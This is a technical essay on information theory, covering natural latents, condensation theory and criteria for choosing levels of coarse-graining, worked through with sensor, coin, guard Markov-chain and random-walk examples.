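Redundancy alone also leaves many classes. Anything we can compute from either reading by itself is a function of the sensors' common information, (A, B), and all 15 partitions of its four values satisfy redundancy. Redundancy therefore narrows the 10,480,142,147 partitions in the sensor example to 15, and adding mediation narrows them to one.

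### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly.

By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ = λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Suppose Λ′ takes some value with probability p given Λ = λ. Then the probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both take that value is p, because they are equal, and p², because they are independent. Only 0 and 1 satisfy p = p², so Λ′ has just one possible value once we know λ.

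A natural latent satisfies both conditions, making it both a mediator and a redundant latent. Every mediator determines every redundant latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. In Shannon's lattice, all the redundant latents therefore lie below it and all the mediators above it. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are isomorphic.

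### What the theorem presupposes

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob has chosen. The theorem gives this guarantee if Alice's latent is natural, but it also requires three things of the two models:

- Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
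- They divide the data into the same observables. A different division can have a different natural latent, or none.
- Bob's latent satisfies mediation.

It is a substantial assumption that Bob's latent mediates between the observables. Without it, Bob could use only A as his latent in the sensor example and let the second reading depend directly on the first, and nobody could recover B from A. Models that predict each word of a text directly from the earlier words also rely on direct dependence between observables.

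The theorem also needs a joint distribution over both latents, which two separate models do not provide. For an exactly redundant latent, this is not a problem because Λ′ = f₁(X₁), and Bob can compute f₁(X₁) inside his own model. In the approximate case, we can choose any joint distribution that preserves each latent's relation to the observables. The bound below depends only on those relations, so it holds for every such choice.

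Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can get her guarantee only if her latent satisfies redundancy. Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because both are mediators. If Bob's latent must determine Alice's in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### How the errors add up

With two observables, the mediation error of Λ is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the observables still share once we know Λ. The redundancy errors of Λ′ are H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then

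H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

We can derive this in two steps. First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), since knowing Λ as well can only help. The other term obeys

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂),

because X₁ shares at least as much information with Λ′ and X₂ together as with Λ′ alone. Here the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₂). Adding everything up gives

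H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch's median differs from it only about 2% of the time, almost always when the bias is close to one half.

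Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first batch's median averages 0.058 bits. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median and contributes no error. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

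If every latent in a collection meets both conditions to within ε, the bound applies to every pair in both directions, so each latent leaves at most 3ε bits unknown about any other. The two ends of a chain of approximately natural latents are therefore within 3ε bits of each other, however long the chain is, so it cannot drift as the chain of 100 bits did.

This bound is only useful if ε is much smaller than the entropy of the latents. For example, the two observables could be the fair coin and the report of the friend who gets it wrong 10% of the time. A constant satisfies redundancy exactly and has a mediation error of 0.53 bits. The coin satisfies mediation exactly and has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.47 bits. Both latents meet the conditions to within 0.53 bits, but the constant contains no information. The bound on the uncertainty about the coin, given the constant, is 0.53 + 0 + 0.47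 = 1 bit, which is the coin's whole entropy. The bound is exact here, so no general argument can improve it.

### When no natural latent exists

The observables may have no natural latent at all. For two observables, the largest redundant latent is their common information C, and their mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(C) + I(X₁; X₂ | C).

An exact natural latent exists only when the last term is zero, which means C accounts for everything the observables share. The sensors meet this condition, but the coin and the friend's report do not, because they have mutual information without common information.

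A very small error rate can eliminate an exact natural latent. If the second sensor misreads A once in a million times, the common information falls from (A, B) to B alone, and no exact natural latent remains. But the pair (A, B) still satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy to within about 0.00002 bits, so little changes in practice.

Most interesting cases are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking for processes in which some features persist while the rest are scrambled. For example, if a system moves randomly from state to state, its early and late states may have the same value of a conserved quantity but otherwise be nearly independent. That quantity is then an approximate natural latent between them.

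How the data is divided into observables matters too. If each roll of a die is a separate observable, the die's bias is far from redundant, because one roll reveals very little about it. The bias is much closer to redundant if the rolls are split into two halves and each half is one observable.

### Latents that contain some noise

The redundancy condition used so far comes from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker one, which requires only that once we know one observable, the other adds no information about the latent (I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0). A latent that satisfies mediation is a stochastic natural latent if it also satisfies the weaker condition, and a deterministic natural latent if it also satisfies the stronger one.

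Stochastic natural latents need not be isomorphic. In the sensor example, we can add an unrelated coin toss to (A, B). Neither sensor reveals the toss, but once we know one reading, the other gives no further information about it. A second modeller can add a different toss, and knowing either latent then leaves 1 bit of the other unknown. If each modeller adds 100 tosses, 100 bits remain unknown.

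In the exact case, we can remove this extra noise and keep a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case is much harder, and in April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for a proof. One suggestion in the discussion of their *$500 Bounty Problem* was to write the latent as a string of bits and discard the noisier bits, but nobody knew whether a procedure like this would always work.

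In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where the symbol ∃ means "there exists". It had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given X₂ alone. The new latent has no connection with X₁ except through X₂, so it satisfies one of the redundancy conditions exactly.
2. Adjust it until no error can fall without another one rising.
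3. Merge all the values that give the same distribution for X₁. At the optimum, any two values that are possible for the same X₂ should have this property, so X₂ determines the merged latent.

A reader illustrated the idea with a foggy mirror and goose pimples. The temperature of a room explains why they are related. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but still doesn't know it exactly. Merging temperatures should leave a latent with two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin respond at about the same temperature.

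The proof was wrong. Its first step relied on an earlier result that the fresh draw keeps the other errors small, and two other researchers showed that this result was invalid.

Lorell produced a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. It establishes that some function Γ of the observables satisfies

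I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

for every latent Λ, where C is a universal constant. The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one.

The first version of the proof had C = 1,771. Others have since reduced this to 698 and then to 96. They have also extended the theorem to more than two observables, with a constant that depends on the number of observables. No constant below about 1.95 can work, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is around 2. If a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, C = 1,771 guarantees only that some deterministic natural latent has an error of at most 1.8 bits, which could exceed that deterministic latent's entropy. With C = 96, the limit is about 0.1 bits.

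A stricter version of the theorem, which would keep the mediation error no larger than before and bound the redundancy errors separately, is false. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample, which we can apply to the coin and the friend's report. Suppose the latent reveals the coin 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to only 0.0047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is too high for the stricter version. Any other function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits in total, 100 times as much as the latent's. This ratio grows without limit as the latent reveals the coin more rarely.

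The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can mix two deterministic ones, here the coin and a constant, in any proportion, but a function of the data cannot. Adding the errors together avoids the problem because the constant is then allowed again, and its total error is only slightly larger than the mixture's.

### Latents that concern only some of the observables

Suppose three sensors read the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) of three fair coins. No information is common to all three readings, so the only redundant latent is a constant. A constant does not mediate between the sensors, because any two of them share a coin. The data therefore have no natural latent, even though their structure is simple.

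In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory called condensation that can describe such cases. It attaches each latent to a set of observables, which *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) calls the latent's scope. For the three sensors, A has the scope {1, 3}, B has {1, 2} and C has {2, 3}. The latents whose scope includes an observable must together determine that observable.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares the theory to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk looks up the answers in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched. One large notebook saves shelf space, but the clerk has to fetch all of it for even the simplest question. If each question has its own notebook, the clerk fetches the same background twice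 when two answers rely on it.

Formally, the observables are the questions and the latents are the notebooks. The conditioned score of a set Q of observables is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose scope strictly contains S), summed over the scopes S that overlap Q.

Each latent counts only for the information it adds to the latents with larger scopes, because the clerk always fetches those along with it. The score cannot be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in Q, because the fetched latents determine them. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains that joint entropy is also the limit on how briefly an ordinary code can describe several variables together. A perfect condensation reaches this limit for every Q at once.

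Kirchner gives an example with three words. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The topic is 1 bit, and each word adds 1 bit of its own. The scores in bits are:

| How the latents store the data | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
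| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic with scope {2, 3}, and word 1 in full | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic with scope {1, 2, 3}, and 1 bit per word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. The single large latent does well when someone asks about all three words, the case ordinary compression covers, but badly when they ask about one. Giving the topic the wrong scope adds a bit whenever someone asks about word 1 together with another word.

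The theory provides a way to score latents but no method for finding good ones. Kirchner took candidates from neural networks and estimated each one's scope from the words it correlated with. In artificial data with seven hidden concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each observable separately. On random windows of 12 word pieces from web text, no method changed the score by more than about 0.1 bits. The observables there were positions in the window, and a concept such as the subject of a sentence has no fixed position, so dividing the text by position may have been unsuitable. Kirchner did not test whether two sets of latents with good scores agree.

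### What two good condensations have in common

Two perfect condensations can disagree about individual latents. In the three-word example, one modeller could store a bit that is 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Another could store the xor of that bit and the topic. Both condensations are perfect, but their latents with scope {1} are independent of each other. Either latent, together with the topic, determines word 1.

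Eisenstat proved that for any scope S, the latent with scope S and all the latents whose scopes contain S form a collection that is isomorphic across all perfect condensations. If S includes every observable, the collection contains only one latent, so that latent is itself unique up to relabelling.

The proof can use the theorem about mediators and redundant latents several times. A condensation is perfect exactly when both each observable determines every latent whose scope includes it and latents depend on one another only through latents with larger scopes.

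Take S = {1, 2, 3}, and let M be the second modeller's collection of latents at or above S. Each of observables 1, 2 and 3 determines M on its own. In the first modeller's condensation, the latents whose scope includes 1 determine observable 1, and therefore M. Those whose scope includes 2 also determine M. These two sets are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents are a mediator, and M is redundant because each set determines it. The shared latents, whose scope includes both 1 and 2, therefore determine M. Repeating the argument with observable 3 shows that the latents whose scope includes 1, 2 and 3 determine M, and these are the first modeller's collection at or above S. Swapping the two modellers proves the other direction.

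Real data seldom allow a perfect condensation, because a single observable rarely determines every latent that affects it. Eisenstat's approximate result (Theorem 6.8 in the 2025 paper) therefore uses groups of observables. Suppose that several groups each nearly determine the same latent in the second condensation. Then the first condensation's latents whose scopes overlap all of these groups nearly determine it too. The error is at most the uncertainty that each group leaves about that latent, plus terms that measure dependence among the first condensation's latents that larger scopes do not explain.

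The modeller chooses the groups. For example, including the group of all observables outside T can exclude a latent with scope T, because T does not overlap that group. Each exclusion is worthwhile only if the remaining observables still nearly determine the target, and each extra group adds to the error. The theorem may therefore require a slightly larger collection of latents than in the perfect case, because some of the information may have leaked into latents with nearby scopes.

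*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a condition called almost perfect condensation that keeps these errors small. There must be few latents, any sufficiently large group of observables within a latent's scope must nearly determine that latent, and latents must depend on one another almost entirely through those with larger scopes. How closely two such condensations match depends on how different the scopes are. A condensation is well-separated if, for any two scopes (leaving aside those with a single observable), at least one contains many observables that the other lacks, where "many" means more than the number needed to recover a latent.

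| Almost perfect condensations | How their latents match |
|---|---|
| Both well-separated | One to one |
| Only one well-separated | Each of its latents matches a group of the other's |
| Neither well-separated | A small set of latents in each determines any given latent in the other |

Eisenstat states these results without publishing a proof. One example that meets the conditions is a collection of dice with unknown, independent biases, where each observation is the sum of one roll each from two different dice. If each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases are well-separated latents. Any other well-separated, almost perfect condensation must then contain a close counterpart of each bias.

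Latents are harder to separate when structure exists at every scale. In a photograph of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's rough position and another the shape of a branch. We can recover the tree's position without the branch's pixels if the branch covers only a few, but we may need them if it covers a third of the tree, which makes the two latents hard to separate. Eisenstat considers well-separatedness too strict for such medium-sized features. For random walks, he expects only that a few latents in one model determine each latent in the other.

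### How the two theories are related

We can turn any natural latent into a condensation by giving it a scope that includes all the observables, and then giving each observable a latent of its own. If the natural latent has a mediation error of at most ε and redundancy errors of at most ε, the score of any set Q is

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_Q | Λ) + ε = H(X_Q) + H(Λ | X_Q) + ε ≤ H(X_Q) + 2ε,

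where the sum is over the observables in Q. The first step uses mediation and the last uses redundancy. An exact natural latent therefore gives a perfect condensation, and the isomorphism of natural latents becomes a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem, the case of a latent with nothing above it.

Conversely, a condensation gives a latent for every group of observables, but usually a weaker kind. We collect all the latents whose scope includes at least two members of the group. This collection mediates between the members, because each remaining latent has at most one of them in its scope. But a single member may not determine the collection. For the three sensors that read (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), the collection is (A, B, C), and it takes two readings to determine all three coins.

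A weak natural latent is one that mediates between the observables and that they still determine when any one of them is left out. Weak natural latents over three or more observables are also unique up to isomorphism. For three observables, suppose that Λ mediates and that any two observables determine Λ′. Given Λ and X₃, the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent and each determines Λ′, so Λ and X₃ together determine Λ′. By the same argument, so do Λ and X₁. Since X₁ and X₃ are independent given Λ, Λ alone determines Λ′.

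A group has an ordinary natural latent when its condensation has no structure at intermediate levels, meaning that any information two members share is shared by all of them. The three sensors don't meet this condition because each coin reaches only two of them. The three words do meet it, and their natural latent is the topic.

The theories also differ in what they describe. Demski points out that condensation includes latents that concern a single observable, such as the noise bits N₁ and N₂, whereas a natural latent contains only information that appears in several places. Condensation therefore accounts for all the data, while a natural latent can describe the overlap between two observables and leave out everything else.

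Neither theory provides a unique latent for the coin and the friend's unreliable report. If a condensation stores the coin with scope {1, 2}, it is perfect except that looking up the report alone takes 1.47 bits instead of 1. If it stores the report there instead, looking up the coin alone takes the same 0.47 extra bits. The two condensations score equally well, but given either one's top latent, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about the other's.

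## Why can relabelling not settle the level of coarse-graining?

Where a natural latent exists, mediation and redundancy determine how much detail it contains. In the sensor example, they select the pair (A, B) over A alone and the first reading. Relabelling cannot determine this, because it never changes how much information a variable carries.

### Merging values loses entropy

Coarse-graining replaces a variable X by a function f(X) that merges some of its values. Since X determines f(X), the entropy of X splits into two parts:

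H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)).

If f merges two values that can both occur, the last term is positive, so f(X) has less entropy than X. For example, merging two of four equally likely states loses 1 bit half the time, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.5. A relabelling leaves the entropy unchanged, so it cannot turn X into f(X), or f(X) back into X.

Grouping variables by symmetry does not settle the level either. A symmetry of the data can exchange the coins A and B, but it preserves probabilities, so it cannot turn A into the pair (A, B). In Shannon's lattice, a relabelling leaves a variable in place, a symmetry moves it to a position with the same entropy, and coarse-graining moves it down.

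The argument requires X to have finite entropy. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses has infinite entropy, and dropping the first toss leaves a sequence with the same distribution. The two sequences are not isomorphic, because the dropped toss is 1 bit that the remaining tosses don't determine, but we can't see this by comparing their entropies. For continuous variables, differential entropy, the usual substitute, isn't invariant under relabelling, since doubling the variable adds 1 bit. In these cases we have to check directly whether f(X) determines X.

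### One process with two natural latents

Suppose two buildings each have two floors, with two rooms on each floor. A guard is equally likely to start in any of the eight rooms and never changes buildings. At every step, the guard picks one of the two rooms on the current floor at random. With probability 1/1,000, the guard first picks one of the building's two floors at random, possibly the current one.

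The guard's position consists of three bits, one each for the building, the floor and the room. It is a Markov chain, so the next position depends on the past only through the present one. The starting room stops affecting the guard's position after one step and the starting floor after roughly 1,000 steps, but the starting building always affects it.

Let the two observables be the guard's position at the start and the position some time later. What latent explains the information they share? After 10 steps, the guard is on a different floor with a probability of only 0.5%, so the later position leaves just 0.045 bits unknown about the original floor. After 10,000 steps, the later position reveals about 1.5 billionths of a bit about it. The table adds up the mediation error and the two redundancy errors of each candidate, in bits:

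| Latent | Entropy | Total error over 10 steps | Total error over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 1.955 | 1.000 |
| Building | 1 | 0.955 | 0.0000000015 |
| Building and starting floor | 2 | 0.045 | 1.000 |
| Full starting position | 3 | 1.045 | 2.000 |

The best latent over 10 steps has four values, one for each floor of each building, while the best over 10,000 steps has two, one for each building. Each is almost unique for its number of steps. The bound on mediators and redundant latents implies that any other latent with a total error of at most 0.045 bits over 10 steps is approximately isomorphic to the four-valued one, with a tolerance of 0.09 bits. Over 10,000 steps, the corresponding tolerance for the two-valued latent is three billionths of a bit.

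The two latents are not relabellings of each other, because one has twice the entropy of the other. The modeller still has to choose between them, and does so by choosing which observables to compare. The uniqueness theorem doesn't help with that choice, because it applies only once the observables are fixed.

The four-valued latent has a total error below 0.1 bits for gaps of up to 26 steps, and the building does for gaps of 1,000 steps or more. Neither works well for gaps in between. After 248 steps, for example, both have a total error of 0.5 bits.

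### Random walks and magnets

The guard's process has clear levels because the guard stays on a floor much longer than in a room, and in a building longer still. In his 2026 research programme for condensation, Eisenstat discusses a random walk, which has no such separation. Each step goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, and the observables are the positions after each step.

We can describe the walk with a tree of latents. We cut the walk in two and take the position at the cut as the latent for the whole walk. We then do the same with each part, and continue until the parts are single steps. The latents near the top give a rough outline of the path, and those further down fill in the detail.

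The future of a random walk depends only on its present position, so the walk before a cut and the walk after it are independent given the position at the cut. This is true of any cut, so every tree exactly satisfies the same Markov condition, under which latents depend on one another only through latents with larger scopes. We therefore can't use this condition to choose where to cut.

Suppose the walk has 1,000 steps. One modeller first cuts it after 500 steps and another after 400. The first modeller's top latent, the position after 500 steps, has an entropy of 5.5 bits. The second modeller's top latent leaves 4.4 of these bits unknown, so the two are far from isomorphic. But the second tree also has cuts further down, on both sides of step 500:

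| What we know from the second tree | Left unknown about the position after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 bits |
| The position after 400 steps | 4.4 bits |
| The positions after 490 and 510 steps | 2.2 bits |
| The positions after 499 and 501 steps | 0.5 bits |

Only the nearest known position on each side matters, so two latents from the second tree are enough to nearly determine the top latent of the first. Eisenstat expects this few-to-one pattern for random walks, rather than a one-to-one match. The second tree may also contain the position after 500 steps, but only near the bottom, as the latent for a very short stretch. The same variable can then be at the coarsest level of one description and almost the finest level of another.

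Eisenstat raises a similar question about the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom on a grid points up or down and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. Near the critical temperature, where the magnet loses its magnetisation, large regions that point up contain smaller regions that point down, which contain still smaller regions that point up. Physicists study such systems by renormalisation. In one version, they replace each small block of atoms with a single coarse-grained variable, then repeat this with blocks of blocks. They can do this in many ways, and what Eisenstat's agreement theorem implies about the variables of two different schemes is an open question.

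### Levels with laws of their own

Another way to look for preferred levels is to find coarse-grained variables that follow their own laws. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such variables to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b, but not on what individual electrons are doing. *Emergence* (2025) adds that someone can control the computer by changing the code, without tracking the electrons.

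Rosas and colleagues consider a detailed process X and a coarse-grained process Z = f(X). They say that Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full past of X does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

The building and the floor together meet this condition. Someone who already knows them can't predict the guard's future floors any better by learning the room.

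Rosas and colleagues find out what each level computes by grouping histories that give the same predictions for the whole future. These groups are called the causal states of the process. The guard's process has only four causal states, one for each floor of each building, because the current room has no influence on what happens next. A coarse-grained process is computationally closed if its causal states are a coarse-graining of the causal states of X. We then get the same result whether we coarse-grain the data before or after finding the causal states. When Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure implies computational closure, but the converse is false.

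For a Markov chain, Z passes a simple test called strong lumpability if all the states it merges into one value have the same probability of moving to each of the other values. Suppose Z records only whether the guard is on the upper floor of the first building. "Elsewhere" then includes the lower floor of that building, from which the guard can reach the upper floor in one step, and the second building, from which the guard never can. The probabilities of moving to that upper floor differ, so Z fails the test.

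The four causal states of the guard's process have 15 partitions, and seven of them pass:

- a constant
- the building
- the floor
- whether the building bit and the floor bit match
- the building, with the floor recorded only in the first building
- the building, with the floor recorded only in the second building
- the building and the floor

Closure therefore removes eight of the 15 partitions but still leaves levels with 1, 2, 3 and 4 values.

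Rosas and colleagues found several closed levels in one of their examples, a random walk on a network. The network's points form communities, with strong connections within each community and weak ones between them. Suppose there are two communities of 10 points and three of 20. The walker's exact location has 80 possible values, its community has five, and the size of its community has two. All three levels are closed. For example, we can predict the size of the walker's next community from the size of the present one, without knowing which community it is in. Renaming the communities leaves all three levels closed and cannot reduce five values to two.

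Informational closure alone does not rule out some uninteresting levels. The guard's room, for example, is closed because nothing predicts the next room. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by looking at causal states. Pure noise has only one, so they treat it as equivalent to a constant.

### Searching over subspaces and scales

Barnett and Seth (2023) use a closely related condition in *Dynamical independence*. A coarse-grained process Y is dynamically independent of the detailed process X if, once we know the past of Y, the past of X does not further improve our prediction of Y's next value. For example, we can predict the average position and total momentum of the stars in a galaxy from the past values of those two quantities, without any information about individual stars. When the condition fails, the extra predictive information in the past of X, measured in bits, tells us how far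 Y is from being dynamically independent.

This measure does not change if we relabel Y, so Barnett and Seth group coarse-grainings into equivalence classes before they search for good ones. Suppose X consists of n numbers that follow linear rules. We can coarse-grain X to m numbers by multiplying it by an m × n matrix. Two such matrices are equivalent if an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other. Each equivalence class then corresponds to an m-dimensional subspace, which takes m(n − m) numbers to specify.

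With n = 9 and m = 6, the matrix has 54 entries. Grouping by relabelling removes 36 of these degrees of freedom, which leaves an 18-dimensional space of subspaces to search. This grouping does not determine m, so Barnett and Seth repeat the search for every m from 1 to 8.

They tested this on a simulated system of nine variables in three groups. Variables 1 and 2 influence each other but are not influenced by the rest. Variables 3 to 6 receive some influence from the first group, and variables 7 to 9 receive some influence from the second. The search started from 100 random subspaces at each scale and found exactly independent subspaces at only two scales. One subspace corresponds to variables 1 and 2, and the other to variables 1 to 6. The first is a coarse-graining of the second, and both are valid levels of the same system.

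This example also shows why we can't look for levels one variable at a time. Variables 1 and 2 depend on each other, so neither is independent on its own, but the pair is. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), which proposed an earlier version of the method, points out that a set of variables can be more independent jointly than its members are separately.

A linear system with randomly chosen coefficients usually has no exactly independent subspace at any scale if each value depends on more than one previous step. Barnett and Seth therefore look for the subspaces at each scale that come closest to independence. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) noted that researchers had by then applied the method only to linear systems.

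### Criteria for choosing a level

When several levels are valid, a modeller who needs a single latent has to bring in a further criterion.

One way to choose a level is minimal sufficiency, which means keeping the coarsest variable that loses no information about some target. If the target is the whole future of the process, this variable is the causal state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) stresses that causal states merge only histories that predict the same future, so the merging is not arbitrary. The coarsest variable is unique up to relabelling, but it depends on the target. We need both the building and the floor to predict the guard's whole future, but only the building to predict which building the guard will be in.

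The criterion is also too strict for most practical purposes. If the target is the guard's exact position after 10,000 steps, the starting floor still carries 1.5 billionths of a bit of information about that position, so a latent that loses no information has to include the starting floor. The canonical form of a latent is too strict in the same way.

**A trade-off between detail and prediction.** The information bottleneck method allows some loss. If Λ is a latent computed from X, and Y is the target, we choose Λ to maximise

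β I(Λ; Y) − I(Λ; X),

where β is the value of a bit of information about the target, relative to the cost of storing a bit about X. Suppose we consider only the four latents in the table for the guard, with the guard's later position as the target. Storing the building costs 1 bit and gives 1 bit of information about the target, so it is worthwhile if β is greater than 1. Storing the room is never worthwhile. The floor depends on the gap:

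| Gap | What the floor reveals about the later position | Storing the floor is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.955 bits | β > 1.05 |
| 248 steps | 0.5 bits | β > 2 |
| 10,000 steps | 1.5 billionths of a bit | β > 680 million |

This gives sensible answers. With β = 1.5, for example, we keep the floor over 10 steps and drop it over 10,000. But the modeller has to choose β as well as the gap. The full method also allows noisy latents, which can store part of the information about the floor, so the amount of detail can increase gradually with β rather than in jumps.

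Other trade-offs can lead to different levels. Rosas and colleagues mention one that divides the information a level processes by the entropy of its causal states. For the guard, the building scores 1/1 = 1 from one step to the next, while the building and floor together score 1.994/2 = 0.997. This measure therefore selects the building, even for someone who wants to find the guard a few steps from now. Rosas and colleagues also mention taking into account the computation needed to work out the coarse-grained variable.

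The latent's intended use often settles the level of coarse-graining. Rosas and colleagues discuss simulations of refugees moving between places. An aid agency needs to know how many people will arrive at each camp, not who they are. Under certain conditions, the numbers at each place are closed, so the agency can simulate them directly, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of places rather than people. Someone looking for a missing relative needs the more detailed model.

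Some purposes also require predicting a variable that isn't closed, and then it can help to store more than that variable. An intruder on the upper floor of the first building may only care whether the guard is there too. That variable failed the lumpability test, so the intruder can predict it better by also tracking which building the guard is in.

We can keep the whole hierarchy of levels instead of choosing one. Rosas and colleagues propose using the strongly lumpable coarse-grainings of the causal states as a "natural blueprint" of a system. For the guard, this blueprint consists of the seven partitions and which of them are coarse-grainings of which. Barnett and Seth similarly combine the best subspaces at all scales into one portrait of the system.

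Condensation can also keep several levels at once. Suppose we observe the guard at the start, after 10 steps and after 10,000 steps. We can give the building a scope that includes all three observations, and the starting floor a scope that includes only the first two. Each observation also gets its own latent for the remaining detail. Looking up any set of observations then takes at most 0.05 bits more than the minimum. We no longer have to choose between the two natural latents from the earlier table, because they have different scopes.

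Keeping the hierarchy seems the best policy when nobody knows how others will use the latents. Two modellers who agree on the detailed process and the definition of closure will find the same hierarchy up to relabelling. But it can contain levels that few people want, such as the two that record the floor in only one building. The modeller also has to choose the bottom level. If we had recorded where the guard stands within each room, the hierarchy might have contained further levels below the ones we found.

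Estimating the hierarchy from data is also hard in practice. Rosas and colleagues say their theory is difficult to apply to large systems mainly because the number of causal states can be very large.

### Do levels belong to the system or to the observer?

Levels might exist only relative to an observer. Someone who checks on the guard every 10 steps will want to record which floor the guard is on, while someone who checks every 10,000 steps will find the floor useless. Observers with different instruments can also observe different variables, and human instruments mostly work at human scales.

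Even the thermodynamics of a gas, the textbook example of successful coarse-graining, involves choices of this kind. To calculate the entropy of a gas by Boltzmann's method, physicists divide the possible positions and momenta of its molecules into cells and count the cells that fit a given large-scale description. Classical mechanics does not determine the size of the cells or which large-scale description to use. The entropy calculated from the exact probability distribution over positions and momenta stays constant in an isolated gas, and it increases only if physicists coarse-grain the distribution.

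The part of this argument about cell size is weaker than it looks. Once the cells are small enough, shrinking them further adds the same amount to the entropy of every large-scale state, so the differences in entropy between states do not depend on the exact size. The choice of large-scale variables matters more, and the best reply to that part of the argument is that some systems have gaps that single out particular variables.

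The guard's process has such gaps. The building and floor together are nearly a natural latent for any observer who compares positions up to 26 steps apart, and the building alone is nearly one for any observer who compares positions at least 1,000 steps apart. The observer's timescale determines which of these variables is useful, but the room is not a natural latent at any timescale.

We can also find the gaps without considering any observer, by calculating the eigenvalues of the matrix that gives the probability of moving from each room to every other room. An eigenvalue measures how much of a pattern in the probabilities survives each step. This matrix has eight:

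| Eigenvalue | How many | How long the pattern lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Forever |
| 0.999 | 2 | About 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 4 | Less than one step |

Two patterns last forever, matching the two values of the building. Four last for about 1,000 steps or more, matching the four combinations of building and floor. Nothing in between would mark out a variable with three values.

A similar gap exists for the temperature of a gas, one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent. Collisions quickly scramble the motion of individual molecules but leave the total energy unchanged, so observers with very different instruments can all find temperature useful over a wide range of times and distances, even though they could have described the gas in many other ways.

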